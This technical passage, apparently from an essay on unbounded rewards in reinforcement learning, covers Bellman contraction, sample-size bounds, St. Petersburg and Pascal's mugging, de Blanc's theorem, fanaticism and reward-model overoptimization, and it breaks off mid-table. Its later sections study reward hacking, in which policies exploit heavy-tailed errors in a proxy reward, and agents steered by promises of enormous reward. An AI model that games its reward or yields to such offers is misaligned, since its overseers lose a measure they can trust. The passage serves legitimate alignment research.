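where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. In words, the new value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for the action that makes this total highest.

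A room is either cold or warm. In a cold room, turning the heater on makes the room warm and leaving it off keeps the room cold, and both actions earn 0. In a warm room, leaving the heater on earns 1 and keeps the room warm. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 10 for warm and 9 for cold. If the initial guess is zero for both, one application of T gives 1 for warm and 0 for cold, and the next gives 1.9 and 0.9. The largest error falls from 10 to 9 to 8.1, so each application multiplies it by 0.9.

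An operator that shrinks distances in this way is a contraction. To see why T is one, take two guesses V₁ and V₂, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. (This measure of distance is called the supremum norm.) Pick a state s, and let a be the best action there according to V₁. That action is also available under V₂, so (TV₂)(s) is at least as large as the total that a gives with V₂. Subtracting the two totals gives

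(TV₁)(s) − (TV₂)(s) ≤ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)]

The reward r(s, a) appears in both totals and cancels, leaving γ times a weighted average of gaps. No gap exceeds D, so the difference is at most γD. Exchanging V₁ and V₂ gives the same bound in the other direction. Applying T once therefore reduces the largest gap to at most γ times its previous size.

Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that exactly one bounded value function V* satisfies V* = TV*, and that applying T repeatedly to any bounded starting guess converges to V*. Rawat calculates that reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 applications at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. If the task has finitely many states and actions, a policy that chooses an action achieving the maximum under V* in every state is optimal.

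The argument works only if the gap D is finite. If every reward lies between −R and R and γ is below 1, all the relevant values lie within R/(1 − γ) of zero, so D is finite. D may be infinite if values can grow without limit, and shrinking an infinite gap by a tenth leaves it infinite.

In the doubling problem, the Bellman equation is V(t) = max{2ᵗ, 0.9 V(t + 1)}. No finite values satisfy it, because V(t) would have to be at least as large as the discounted payoff of every later stopping time, and those payoffs grow without limit. A Bellman equation can also have too many solutions when V is allowed to be unbounded. Suppose the state moves from t to t + 1 forever and every reward is zero. The equation becomes V(t) = 0.9 V(t + 1), and the true value is V = 0. But V(t) = 1/0.9ᵗ also satisfies it, because each state's value depends only on a larger value one step later. Requiring V to be bounded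 rules out this second solution.

Some proofs about training algorithms also assume bounded rewards. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, using the one next state that the agent observes in place of an average over possible next states. Rawat gives a proof that these estimates converge to the correct values if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many states and actions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink suitably. Bounded rewards help limit the variance of the noise in each update. Large neural networks generally lack such guarantees even when rewards are bounded.

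Without discounting, γ equals 1 and the proof above no longer shows that the operator is a contraction. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) recovers a contraction by dividing values by a weight related to how long the run can last, provided that the agent cannot postpone the end indefinitely. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) handles undiscounted stopping problems without a contraction, but it assumes that a cautious policy, which waits at least as long as any policy worth considering, stops with probability one. Both assumptions exclude an agent that waits forever. For average reward, *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a measure of distance under which a version of the operator contracts, again under added assumptions.

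### Measuring values against a growing weight

Economists often need unbounded rewards, for example in models where wealth can grow forever. They usually divide each value by a positive function w(s) that grows with the state. The distance between two guesses at the value function, V₁ and V₂, is then the largest value of |V₁(s) − V₂(s)|/w(s), which is their distance in the weighted supremum norm. A value function that grows without limit can still be a finite distance from zero if w grows as fast.

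The repair has two conditions. The size of every reward available in state s must be at most a fixed multiple of w(s). The expected value of w after one step must also be at most λ times its present value, whatever the agent does:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) ≤ λ w(s)

The earlier proof then needs only one change. D now stands for the weighted distance, so the gap in each next state is at most D × w(s′). The average gap is at most D × λ × w(s), and multiplying by γ and dividing by w(s) gives a bound of γλD. If γλ is below 1, the Bellman operator is a contraction again. Rawat notes that λ may exceed 1, as long as γ is small enough to keep γλ below 1.

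Suppose an agent can double its wealth at every step and receives a reward equal to the wealth it withdraws. With w equal to wealth, λ = 2, so at γ = 0.9 the product γλ is 1.8, the same factor by which the value of stopping grew at each step. The condition fails because the product is not below 1. It would hold only if γ were below 0.5. If each step instead doubled wealth with probability 0.05 and otherwise left it unchanged, w would grow by 5 percent on average. The product at γ = 0.9 would then be 0.945, so the condition would hold even though wealth would still have no upper limit.

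The outcome also depends on how quickly reward grows with wealth. Suppose the reward is the base-2 logarithm of the amount withdrawn, with both wealth and withdrawals at least 1. If w = 10 + log₂(wealth), doubling the wealth adds 1 to w, which is at least 10, so λ is at most 1.1 and the product is at most 0.99. A task with doubling wealth therefore passes the test it failed when rewards were proportional to wealth.

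A task that fails the test may still have a solution, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, objects that the condition restricts growth in every state separately. At a discount factor of 0.95, it requires the expected return on savings to stay below about 5 percent every year, though stocks can easily do better. He replaces it with a condition on long-run growth. Suppose wealth alternates between growing by 20 percent one year and shrinking by 10 percent the next. The ordinary test fails in the good years, because 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, which is above 1. Over a full two-year cycle, the factor is 0.95² × 1.2 × 0.9, or about 0.97, which satisfies Toda's condition.

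For a class of savings problems, Toda also shows that his condition is almost necessary. If the long-run factor is below 1, the Bellman equation has a unique solution that grows no faster than the chosen weight. If the factor is above 1, the optimal value is infinite. To prove the infinite case, he considers a plan that saves everything until step T and then spends it all, and he lets T grow. This is another form of the doubling problem. If wealth doubles each step and the satisfaction from spending c is proportional to the square root of c, the factor is 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, and the optimal value is still infinite. With the tenth root, the factor is about 0.96 and the value is finite.

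Rewards with no lower limit cause a different problem. In many savings models, spending nothing gives a reward of minus infinity, and the agent can choose to spend nothing in any state, so no finite weight can bound all the available rewards. Ma and Stachurski (2019), in *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below*, rewrite the Bellman equation in terms of the expected value after an action, before the next period's income is known. If that income keeps the expected reward from falling without limit, the rewritten problem has bounded values and the usual contraction property. They prove that an optimal policy exists under further conditions. Designers who want to give disasters an unlimited penalty could use this method only if the agent can always avoid an infinite expected loss from the next step on.

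### How many test runs a guarantee needs

Even when an expected return exists, an engineer usually has to estimate it from a finite number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a guarantee when the returns lie in a known range of width W. For n independent runs of a fixed policy, the probability that their average differs from the expected return by ε or more is at most

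2 exp(−2nε²/W²)

Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = W² ln 40 / (2ε²)

For W = 1 and ε = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement of about 185 runs. For W = 1,000 and the same ε, it gives about 184 million, because the required number grows with the square of the width. These figures cover the worst case, but the second is only about twice what the usual normal approximation would give for a policy whose returns were 0 half of the time and 1,000 the other half, which is about 96 million runs.

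Only the ratio of W to ε enters the formula, so measuring rewards in different units does not change the number of runs needed. That number is large when the range is large compared with the differences the engineer cares about. Discounting does not solve this problem for long tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can range from 0 to 100, and estimating the mean to within 0.1 takes about 1.84 million runs.

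The range also has to be known in advance, because the test runs may not show it. Suppose a policy has a return of 1 in almost every run and −10 million in one run out of a million. Its expected return is about −9, but the engineer has a 99.98 percent chance of seeing only returns of 1 in 185 runs. If the engineer inferred from those runs that returns always lie between 0 and 1, they would wrongly conclude with high confidence that the mean is near 1.

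When returns have no known range, a guarantee needs another assumption, commonly a known limit on the variance. If the standard deviation is at most 0.5, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the average of 500 runs is within 0.1 of the mean with 95 percent confidence. The plain average needs many more runs for near-certainty. Under the same inequality, reducing the chance of an error larger than 0.1 to one in a million requires 25 million runs.

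A better estimator divides the runs into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. A few extreme returns can distort the averages of the groups that contain them, but they distort the median only if they affect about half of all groups. In this example, 11,100 runs in 111 groups of 100 are enough to reduce the chance of error below one in a million.

*Bandits with Heavy Tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2013) applies estimators of this kind to bandits, tasks in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. With these estimators and a known bound on the variance, total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, as it does for bounded rewards. Under weaker assumptions, which allow infinite variance, regret can grow faster as the options become harder to tell apart. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed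 Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) extends the approach to tasks with many states and shows that learning heavy-tailed rewards eventually becomes harder than learning how the environment responds to actions.

These results replace one assumption with another, and data alone cannot confirm either. Any finite set of returns is compatible with an infinite variance, because the extreme values may be too rare to have appeared. To justify the assumption, an engineer needs some knowledge of how the task produces its rewards. If the extremes are errors in a proxy reward, the policy may also learn to produce them during training.

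### When there is an optimal agent

Some safety arguments assume that a sufficiently capable agent would follow the optimal policy, and then ask what that policy would do. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state conditions under which such a policy exists. If the task has finitely many states and actions, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is below 1, then at least one policy is optimal from every starting state. They describe the range from 0 to 1 as involving no loss of generality, but this holds only for bounded rewards, because no rescaling fits an unbounded reward into a finite range.

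In the problem with payoff 1 − 1/t, no optimal agent exists for an argument to describe, but the argument may still work if it is restated for near-optimal agents. If every policy within 0.01 of the upper limit behaves dangerously, the conclusion applies to any agent that performs that well. This restatement doesn't work for the doubling problem, because every policy with a finite expected return has infinite regret. An argument about that problem has to specify which policies it covers, or add a condition such as a time limit and show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the limit chosen.

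Particular policies can be compared even when no optimal policy exists. In the doubling problem, stopping at step 20 has a higher expected return than stopping at step 10. Such comparisons are enough to support a claim that the objective favors longer waiting.

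## When tiny probabilities of enormous reward decide the choice

When rewards have no upper limit, an outcome's reward may be large enough to make up for its rarity, however rare it is. One policy can then rank above another because of an event that almost certainly won't happen.

### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, the player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the game pays 2ⁿ dollars. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so every value of n adds exactly one dollar to the expected payoff:

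E = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected payout is infinite, so a player who maximizes expected money should pay any price for a ticket, even though three games in four pay 4 dollars or less.

No casino could pay every prize. If the most it can pay is 2⁴⁰ dollars, about 1.1 trillion, the first 40 terms contribute one dollar each and all longer games together contribute one more, so the expected payoff falls from infinity to 41 dollars. But 21 of those dollars come from the roughly one in a million games that begin with 20 tails.

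In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of money to a person grows like its logarithm. On a base-2 scale, a prize of 2ⁿ dollars is then worth n, and the expected value of the game is only 2. But if the game pays 2^(2ⁿ) dollars instead, the logarithm of the prize is 2ⁿ, and the expected value is infinite again. The same method gives an infinite expected utility for any utility function (a rule that gives the value of each outcome to the agent) without an upper limit, because for every n, some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If utility can never exceed 100, no game has an expected utility above 100.

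### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment named after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God, the agent has to estimate the probabilities itself, unlike in the St. Petersburg game, where the odds are known. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for a wallet containing $100 and promises to return tomorrow with a much larger reward. The passer-by thinks the chance of this is one in a billion. If the promised reward is worth a million dollars, the expected gain is a tenth of a cent, so keeping the wallet is better. The stranger then promises a reward worth 10²⁰ dollars instead. If the passer-by's probability stays the same, the expected gain is now 100 billion dollars.

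The passer-by can answer that bigger promises are less believable. This answer works against every offer only if the probability that the promise will be kept falls at least as fast as the promise grows. A promise of 10¹⁰⁰ dollars, for example, would need a probability below 10⁻⁹⁸.

Many formal theories of learning assign probabilities that fall much more slowly than this, because they base each hypothesis's probability on the length of its shortest description. Each extra symbol divides the probability by a roughly constant factor. Changing the reward in a hypothesis from 10^10 to 10^(10^10) takes only a few more symbols, which might make the hypothesis a thousand times less probable, but the reward grows from a number with ten zeros to one with ten billion zeros.

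A second answer is that refusing also has a tiny chance of an enormous reward, and that the two chances cancel out, but they would have to cancel almost perfectly. If the probabilities are 1.000001 × 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ and each reward is 10¹⁰⁰, the expected values still differ by 10⁶⁴.

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) calls Nick Bostrom's version of the mugging a compelling reductio ad absurdum, although the paper defends the kind of choice that the mugging is meant to ridicule. The mugging also illustrates a security problem for an ideal agent with an unbounded reward, because anyone who can describe a large enough reward could control what the agent does.

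### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a broad class of ideal agents has this problem with every untested action. In his model, the environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number (the agent's input) and returns another (the outcome). The agent has tried finitely many inputs and considers every computable function that fits the results. The theorem has two conditions:

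- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and some computable rule turns the number of a function's program into a positive lower bound on that probability. The rule "at least 1/2ⁿ for program number n" would do.
- The utility of outcomes is unbounded, and its absolute size is never below that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the series that defines the expected utility of any untried input does not converge.

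The proof compares two rates of growth. For an untried input k, let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives on k, ignoring programs that never finish. For any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. (B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, a sequence that no program can compute.) De Blanc then turns each program that finishes on k into a hypothesis about the environment that agrees with the agent's data on every input already tried. On any other input, the hypothesis searches for the first outcome whose utility is certain to be at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output on k.

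This conversion is mechanical, so the probabilities of the new hypotheses have a computable lower bound. B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. For infinitely many hypotheses, the size of the utility is therefore at least one divided by the probability, so each contributes a term of size 1 or more and the series cannot converge. Since bounded utilities always give convergent sums, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities under such a prior exactly when it is bounded.

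The later paper *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes over time and values whole sequences of observations. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is one example, and it chooses actions by comparing the expected utilities of policies. If a computation can certify arbitrarily high utilities from finite stretches of observation, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it can also certify arbitrarily low utilities, every policy's expected utility is undefined. More experience does not help, because for any finite history there are environments that reproduce it and then deliver an enormous utility, and observing that history never makes those environments less probable.

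De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The utility could depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, in which case the theorem does not apply and whether the expected utility converges depends on the details. The utility could be uncomputable. For example, the length of the shortest program that produces the observations is unbounded, but its expectation is finite. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. Finally, the utility could be bounded, which he suggests is the simplest way. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is bounded, so the theorem does not apply to an agent with that objective.

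### A contradiction without a utility function

De Blanc's theorem leaves open whether a rule other than expected utility could rank the gambles. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a short proof that limits these alternatives. The proof concerns preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). It does not assume that the preferences come from a utility function, that they are transitive, or that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries.

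Suppose that z is a neutral outcome and that x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are better and better outcomes. Write A < B when the agent strictly prefers B to A. The simplest version of the proof has three conditions:

- *Antisymmetry.* The agent never has both A < B and B < A.
- *Unbounded utilities.* The agent prefers a coin toss between z and x₁ to z itself, and for every n it prefers a coin toss between z and xₙ₊₁ to getting xₙ for certain. In effect, each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before.
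- *Dominance.* If the agent replaces every lottery in a mixture with a better one and keeps the weights the same, the new mixture is better than the old one.

Now take the lottery

L = ½ z + ¼ x₁ + ⅛ x₂ + 1/16 x₃ + …

and replace each outcome with the coin toss that the agent prefers to it. In place of z, use the toss between z and x₁. In place of x₁, use the toss between z and x₂, and so on. By Dominance, the resulting lottery is better than L.

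In the new lottery, z receives half of each weight in L, for a total of ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. The outcome x₁ receives half of the weight that z had, or ¼, x₂ receives half of the weight that x₁ had, or ⅛, and so on. The new lottery is therefore L itself, so L is better than L, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

If utilities are bounded, no sequence of outcomes can keep doubling in value, so the second condition fails. Another option is to treat any two infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable. This violates Dominance, because the agent then sees no improvement when someone adds a dollar to every prize in L.

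Ignoring very small probabilities also violates Dominance, even for mixtures with only a few outcomes. Suppose an agent ignores any probability below one in 1,000. It prefers a one-in-800 chance of 10,000 to a certain 10, because the expected values are 12.5 and 10. If a coin toss then decides whether it gets its choice or nothing, the chance of the large prize falls to one in 1,600, which the agent ignores. It now prefers the option with the smaller prize, although the coin toss halved the chance of both prizes.

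Another option is to refuse to rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. This drops an assumption behind all three conditions, that the agent has preferences over arbitrary probability distributions. But an agent that can think of ever larger universes may find it hard to say which finite list of outcomes represents its beliefs.

### When extreme outcomes are improbable enough

Defenders of unbounded utility reply that it causes trouble only when combined with certain probabilities. They argue that if large utilities become improbable quickly enough, the expected utility is finite and the lack of an upper limit does no harm. Suppose an outcome worth 2ⁿ has probability 3/4ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The utilities are unbounded, but the expected utility is 3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3.

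Familiar distributions also have this property. A normally distributed score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has no upper limit, yet values above 6 add only about six billionths to its mean. Prospects with finite expectations still have finite expectations after an agent mixes finitely many of them or updates on evidence that had a positive probability. The lottery L never arises for an agent that restricts itself to such prospects.

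The restriction requires the agent to give a probability of exactly zero to facing a St. Petersburg game with unlimited prizes, because even one chance in a trillion would make its overall expectation infinite. One proposal is to reduce the prior probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the utility at stake. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this prior because the theorem requires a computable lower bound, and there is none when the reduction depends on the output of a program that may never finish. But a defender of the proposal would have to explain why large opportunities should be less likely just because the agent values them highly.

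Even when the expectation is finite, rare events can decide it, as with the effectively unbounded rewards described earlier.

### Whether refusing is irrational

Philosophers call the view that one should accept these gambles "fanaticism". Under Wilkinson's definition, for any guaranteed value v and any probability ε above zero, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. In his main example, a donor can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Maximizing expected value favors the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

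Many people find it absurd to let a tiny probability of enormous reward decide a choice. The philosopher Tarsney describes a choice between a long and happy life for certain and a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of an even better life and instant death otherwise. He expects most people to judge the certain life more rational, however good the alternative would be. Wilkinson answers that human intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

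Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every alternative also has an unattractive consequence. A sequence of trades shows why. An agent starts with a good outcome for certain and trades it for a 99 percent chance of something ten times as good. It then repeatedly gives up one percent of its remaining probability for another tenfold improvement. Each trade looks reasonable, but after 1,375 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in a million.

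Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts every exchange and also ranks the last gamble above the starting point. They call a theory timid if it permits refusing some small increase in risk no matter how large the prize becomes. The remaining option is to accept every exchange but deny that the last gamble is better than the starting point, which means denying that "better than" is transitive. Francis's *Summary*, a digest of their paper, illustrates recklessness with someone who borrows from a violent loan shark to celebrate a lottery win that hasn't happened yet, and timidity with someone who never walks to the shops for fear of being hit by a car.

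Bounded utility makes an agent timid. Suppose utility cannot exceed 1 and the agent already has an outcome worth 0.995. A 99 percent chance of a better outcome, with utility 0 otherwise, is worth at most 0.99, so the agent will refuse the gamble however good that outcome is.

Wilkinson argues that theories that reject fanaticism make the ranking of options depend on remote events that the choice can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. Suppose an agent gives a world with total value x the bounded utility x/(x + 1), and must choose between a certain gain of 1 and an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing. If the rest of history contributed nothing, the expected utilities are 0.5 and about 0.455, so the certain gain is better. If the rest of history contributed 100, they are about 0.9902 and 0.9905, so the gamble is better. The agent would therefore need to know how much value the rest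 of history contributed before it could choose.

The dispute is still open. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call the question philosophically contentious and cite *On the Offense against Fanaticism* by Bottomley and Williamson (2025) as a direct rebuttal of Wilkinson. Engineers can choose a reward without settling the dispute. Even if human values have no upper limit, a designer may prefer an agent that turns down some good gambles over one that can be controlled with a large enough promise.

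### A gamble repeated 100 times

Rare outcomes can decide a choice even when every single bet is ordinary. Suppose an agent starts with one unit of wealth and stakes all of it on a fair coin, 100 times in a row. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average factor per round is 1.05, so the expected wealth at the end is

1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131

times the stake. A typical run has 50 heads and 50 tails. One of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median result is

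0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

times the stake. The agent needs at least 56 heads to end with more than it had at the start, and the chance of this is about 14 percent. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads. These happen about 16 times in a million and multiply the stake by more than a million.

An agent that maximizes expected wealth stakes everything in every round, because each unit it bets returns 1.05 on average. The table compares this policy with one that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth by staking a quarter of its current wealth each round. The last column shows the mean when wealth above 10 earns no further reward.

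| Share staked each round | Mean | Median | Chance of ending ahead | Mean with reward capped at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 131 | 0.005 | 14% | 0.81 |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% | 2.9 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

With the cap, staking everything is worse than not betting at all. Without the cap, the mean result of staking everything grows without limit as the number of rounds increases, while the probability that the agent still has even a thousandth of its original stake tends to zero.

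### High expectations and likely success

Cross and colleagues state the conditions under which such a gap cannot last. They describe an optimizer as a rule that takes a value function g and a starting distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution that depends on its optimizing power k. With no power the distribution stays as it was, and more power does not reduce the expected value of g. They also require two things of an optimizer as k grows without limit:

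- For every level M below the highest value of g, the probability that g exceeds M tends to 1.
- The expected value of g tends to its highest value.

Their Proposition 3.1 proves that these two requirements are equivalent if g is bounded. If g never exceeds g_max, the expectation is at most g_max times the probability that g exceeds M, plus M times the remaining probability. Rearranging gives

P(g > M) ≥ (E[g] − M)/(g_max − M)

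If g lies between 0 and 1, an expectation of 0.99 guarantees at least a 90 percent chance of a state worth more than 0.9, and an expectation of 0.999 guarantees at least a 99 percent chance. This guaranteed probability tends to 1 as the expectation approaches g_max. Conversely, if g has a finite minimum and almost always exceeds M, the rare bad states have little effect on the average, so the expectation ends up at M or higher. This holds for every M below g_max.

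Cross and colleagues note that without an upper bound on reward, an optimizer could put nearly all of the probability on worthless states and still raise the expected reward, by giving a tiny probability to more and more valuable states. For example, at power k it might choose a state worth k² with probability 1/k and a worthless state otherwise, which gives an expected reward of k. At k = 1,000, the expected reward is 1,000, but the outcome is worthless 99.9 percent of the time. Without a lower bound, the expected reward can fall without limit even as the best state becomes nearly certain, for example if a state worth −k² has probability 1/k and k keeps growing.

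If the bound is very large, the guarantee is weak unless the expectation is close to the bound. If g can reach a billion, an expectation of 1,000 guarantees only about a one-in-a-million chance of a state worth more than 1. The proposition also applies only to success as measured by g, and the same paper proves that optimizing a bounded proxy can still end in catastrophe.

### Rewards that training never samples

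These results are about ideal agents. REINFORCE and related training algorithms learn only from returns they have sampled, and an average of finitely many finite returns always exists. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to these algorithms because they have no prior over possible worlds.

Suppose one action gives a reward of a billion with probability one in a million and nothing otherwise, while another always gives a reward of 1. The first action has an expected reward of 1,000, so the ideal agent takes it. But a training algorithm that tries it 10,000 times has a 99 percent chance of getting only zeros. If that happens, the policy shifts towards the safe action and tries the risky one less often, which makes the algorithm less likely to sample the large reward later.

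If the prize does appear, that one sample can outweigh everything the policy has learned so far. Two training runs with the same objective but different random seeds can therefore produce opposite policies. With ten million trials, the chance of finding the prize at least once is above 99.99 percent, so training on many more trials removes some of the difference between the algorithm and the ideal agent.

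Sample size has a milder effect in the repeated gamble. Over ten runs, the average result of staking everything is below 3.5 about three times out of four, and 3.5 is the true mean of staking a quarter. A learner that compares the two policies on such small batches will usually favor staking a quarter, although staking everything has the higher expected reward. In the St. Petersburg game, the average payoff per game never settles. It tends to rise by about 10 dollars each time the number of games grows a thousandfold, so the learner's estimate depends on how long it has been playing.

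In these games, the agent cannot change the odds of the fair coin, but a policy that triggers a rare reward model error once by accident may learn to trigger it often.

Some learning systems assign values to outcomes they have not sampled. A neural network that estimates the value of each action does so even for untried actions, and its estimates can be far too high. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can search for rewards that the model predicts but no run has produced. A language model can read the stranger's offer in Pascal's mugging and multiply the promised reward by its probability, even if it never received a reward of that kind in training. Whether it would then hand over the wallet depends on how its training leads it to use the result.

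## When errors in the reward have no bound

In training, an enormous reward is more likely to come from a mistake in the proxy than from a real prize. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X:

U = V + X

Training uses only U, the sum of V and X. A policy with a higher average U may have a higher average V, a higher average X, or both, and which of them rises depends largely on how often each takes extreme values.

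If the true reward V and the error X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average V among responses with U above 10 is about 5, so true reward and error contribute equally. If the error instead exceeds any level t ≥ 1 with probability 1/t², it exceeds 10 once in 100 responses, whereas V exceeds 10 about once in 10²³. Nearly every response with U above 10 then has a large error, and the average V among them is only about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers that average to about 0.02.

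The general warning is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, citation counts may be a fair guide to good science until universities start hiring by them.

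### Overoptimization curves

Researchers need to know the true reward to observe Goodhart's law in a language model, but human judgments are too slow to collect after every update. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model.

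For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 3 and b = 1, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 55 nats and is back at its starting level at about 403 nats.

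Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for best-of-n and similar sampling methods, under stated conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger, so if it rises and then falls, it cannot recover.

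Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because allowing more risks overoptimization. They tested this with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting samples, without training a policy.

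In all these experiments the "true" reward is itself the output of a model, so they show how one imperfect score diverges from another, and people might disagree with both scores.

### The KL-penalized objective

Developers use the KL penalty in RLHF to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. With the penalty, the policy π maximizes

E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is a positive number that sets the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. The best policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted:

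π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the starting model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). Only the second term depends on π, and the KL divergence is positive unless π equals π\*, so π\* is the only maximizer.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses this solution to show how errors in the proxy affect the policy. If the starting model gives two outputs the same probability, the ratio of their new probabilities is exp(ΔU/β), where ΔU is the difference in their proxy rewards. For a difference of 2, the ratio is about 7.4 when β = 1 and about 485 million when β = 0.1. If the proxy ranks the two outputs in the wrong order, the policy favors the worse one by the same factor.

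Developers expected the penalty to limit the effect of reward errors. A reward model learns from a limited set of responses and may overrate those unlike anything in its training data, but a policy that stays close to the starting model should produce few such responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives this reason and reports that, with an ordinary proxy reward, policies trained with the penalty did much better than those trained without it.

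Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach but did not measurably improve the gold score. The two findings are compatible if the penalty helps mainly by keeping the policy from moving too far, in which case stopping training early might work as well.

The penalty grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity under the starting model, so it can offset errors in the reward only if they grow no faster than that. Suppose the starting model gives a response a probability of one in a million. With β = 1, the penalty for producing that response every time is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so doing so is worthwhile once the response scores 13.8 above the average. For a response a million times rarer, the penalty is only another 13.8 nats higher.

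### Why heavy-tailed errors are cheap

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In the definition Kwa and colleagues use, e^(sx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. The rarity of values above x, measured in nats as log(1/P(X > x)), is therefore smaller than any given fraction of x once x is large enough.

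Theorem 1 of "Catastrophic Goodhart" states that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, every target M and every ε > 0, there is a distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε. The proof constructs it by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t and scaling down the probability of everything below t. The mean rises by roughly c or more, because values above t, weighted by their total probability of c/t, contribute at least c. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

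Take again an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t². The chance that it exceeds 1,000,000 is 10⁻¹². Raising this chance to 0.00001 adds at least 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to the mean, apart from a negligible loss elsewhere. The cost is

0.00001 × log(0.00001/10⁻¹²) − 0.00001 ≈ 0.00015 nats

where the second term comes from the slight reduction in all other probabilities. Higher thresholds give the same increase for less:

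| Threshold t | Chance of X > t before | Chance after | KL divergence (nats) |
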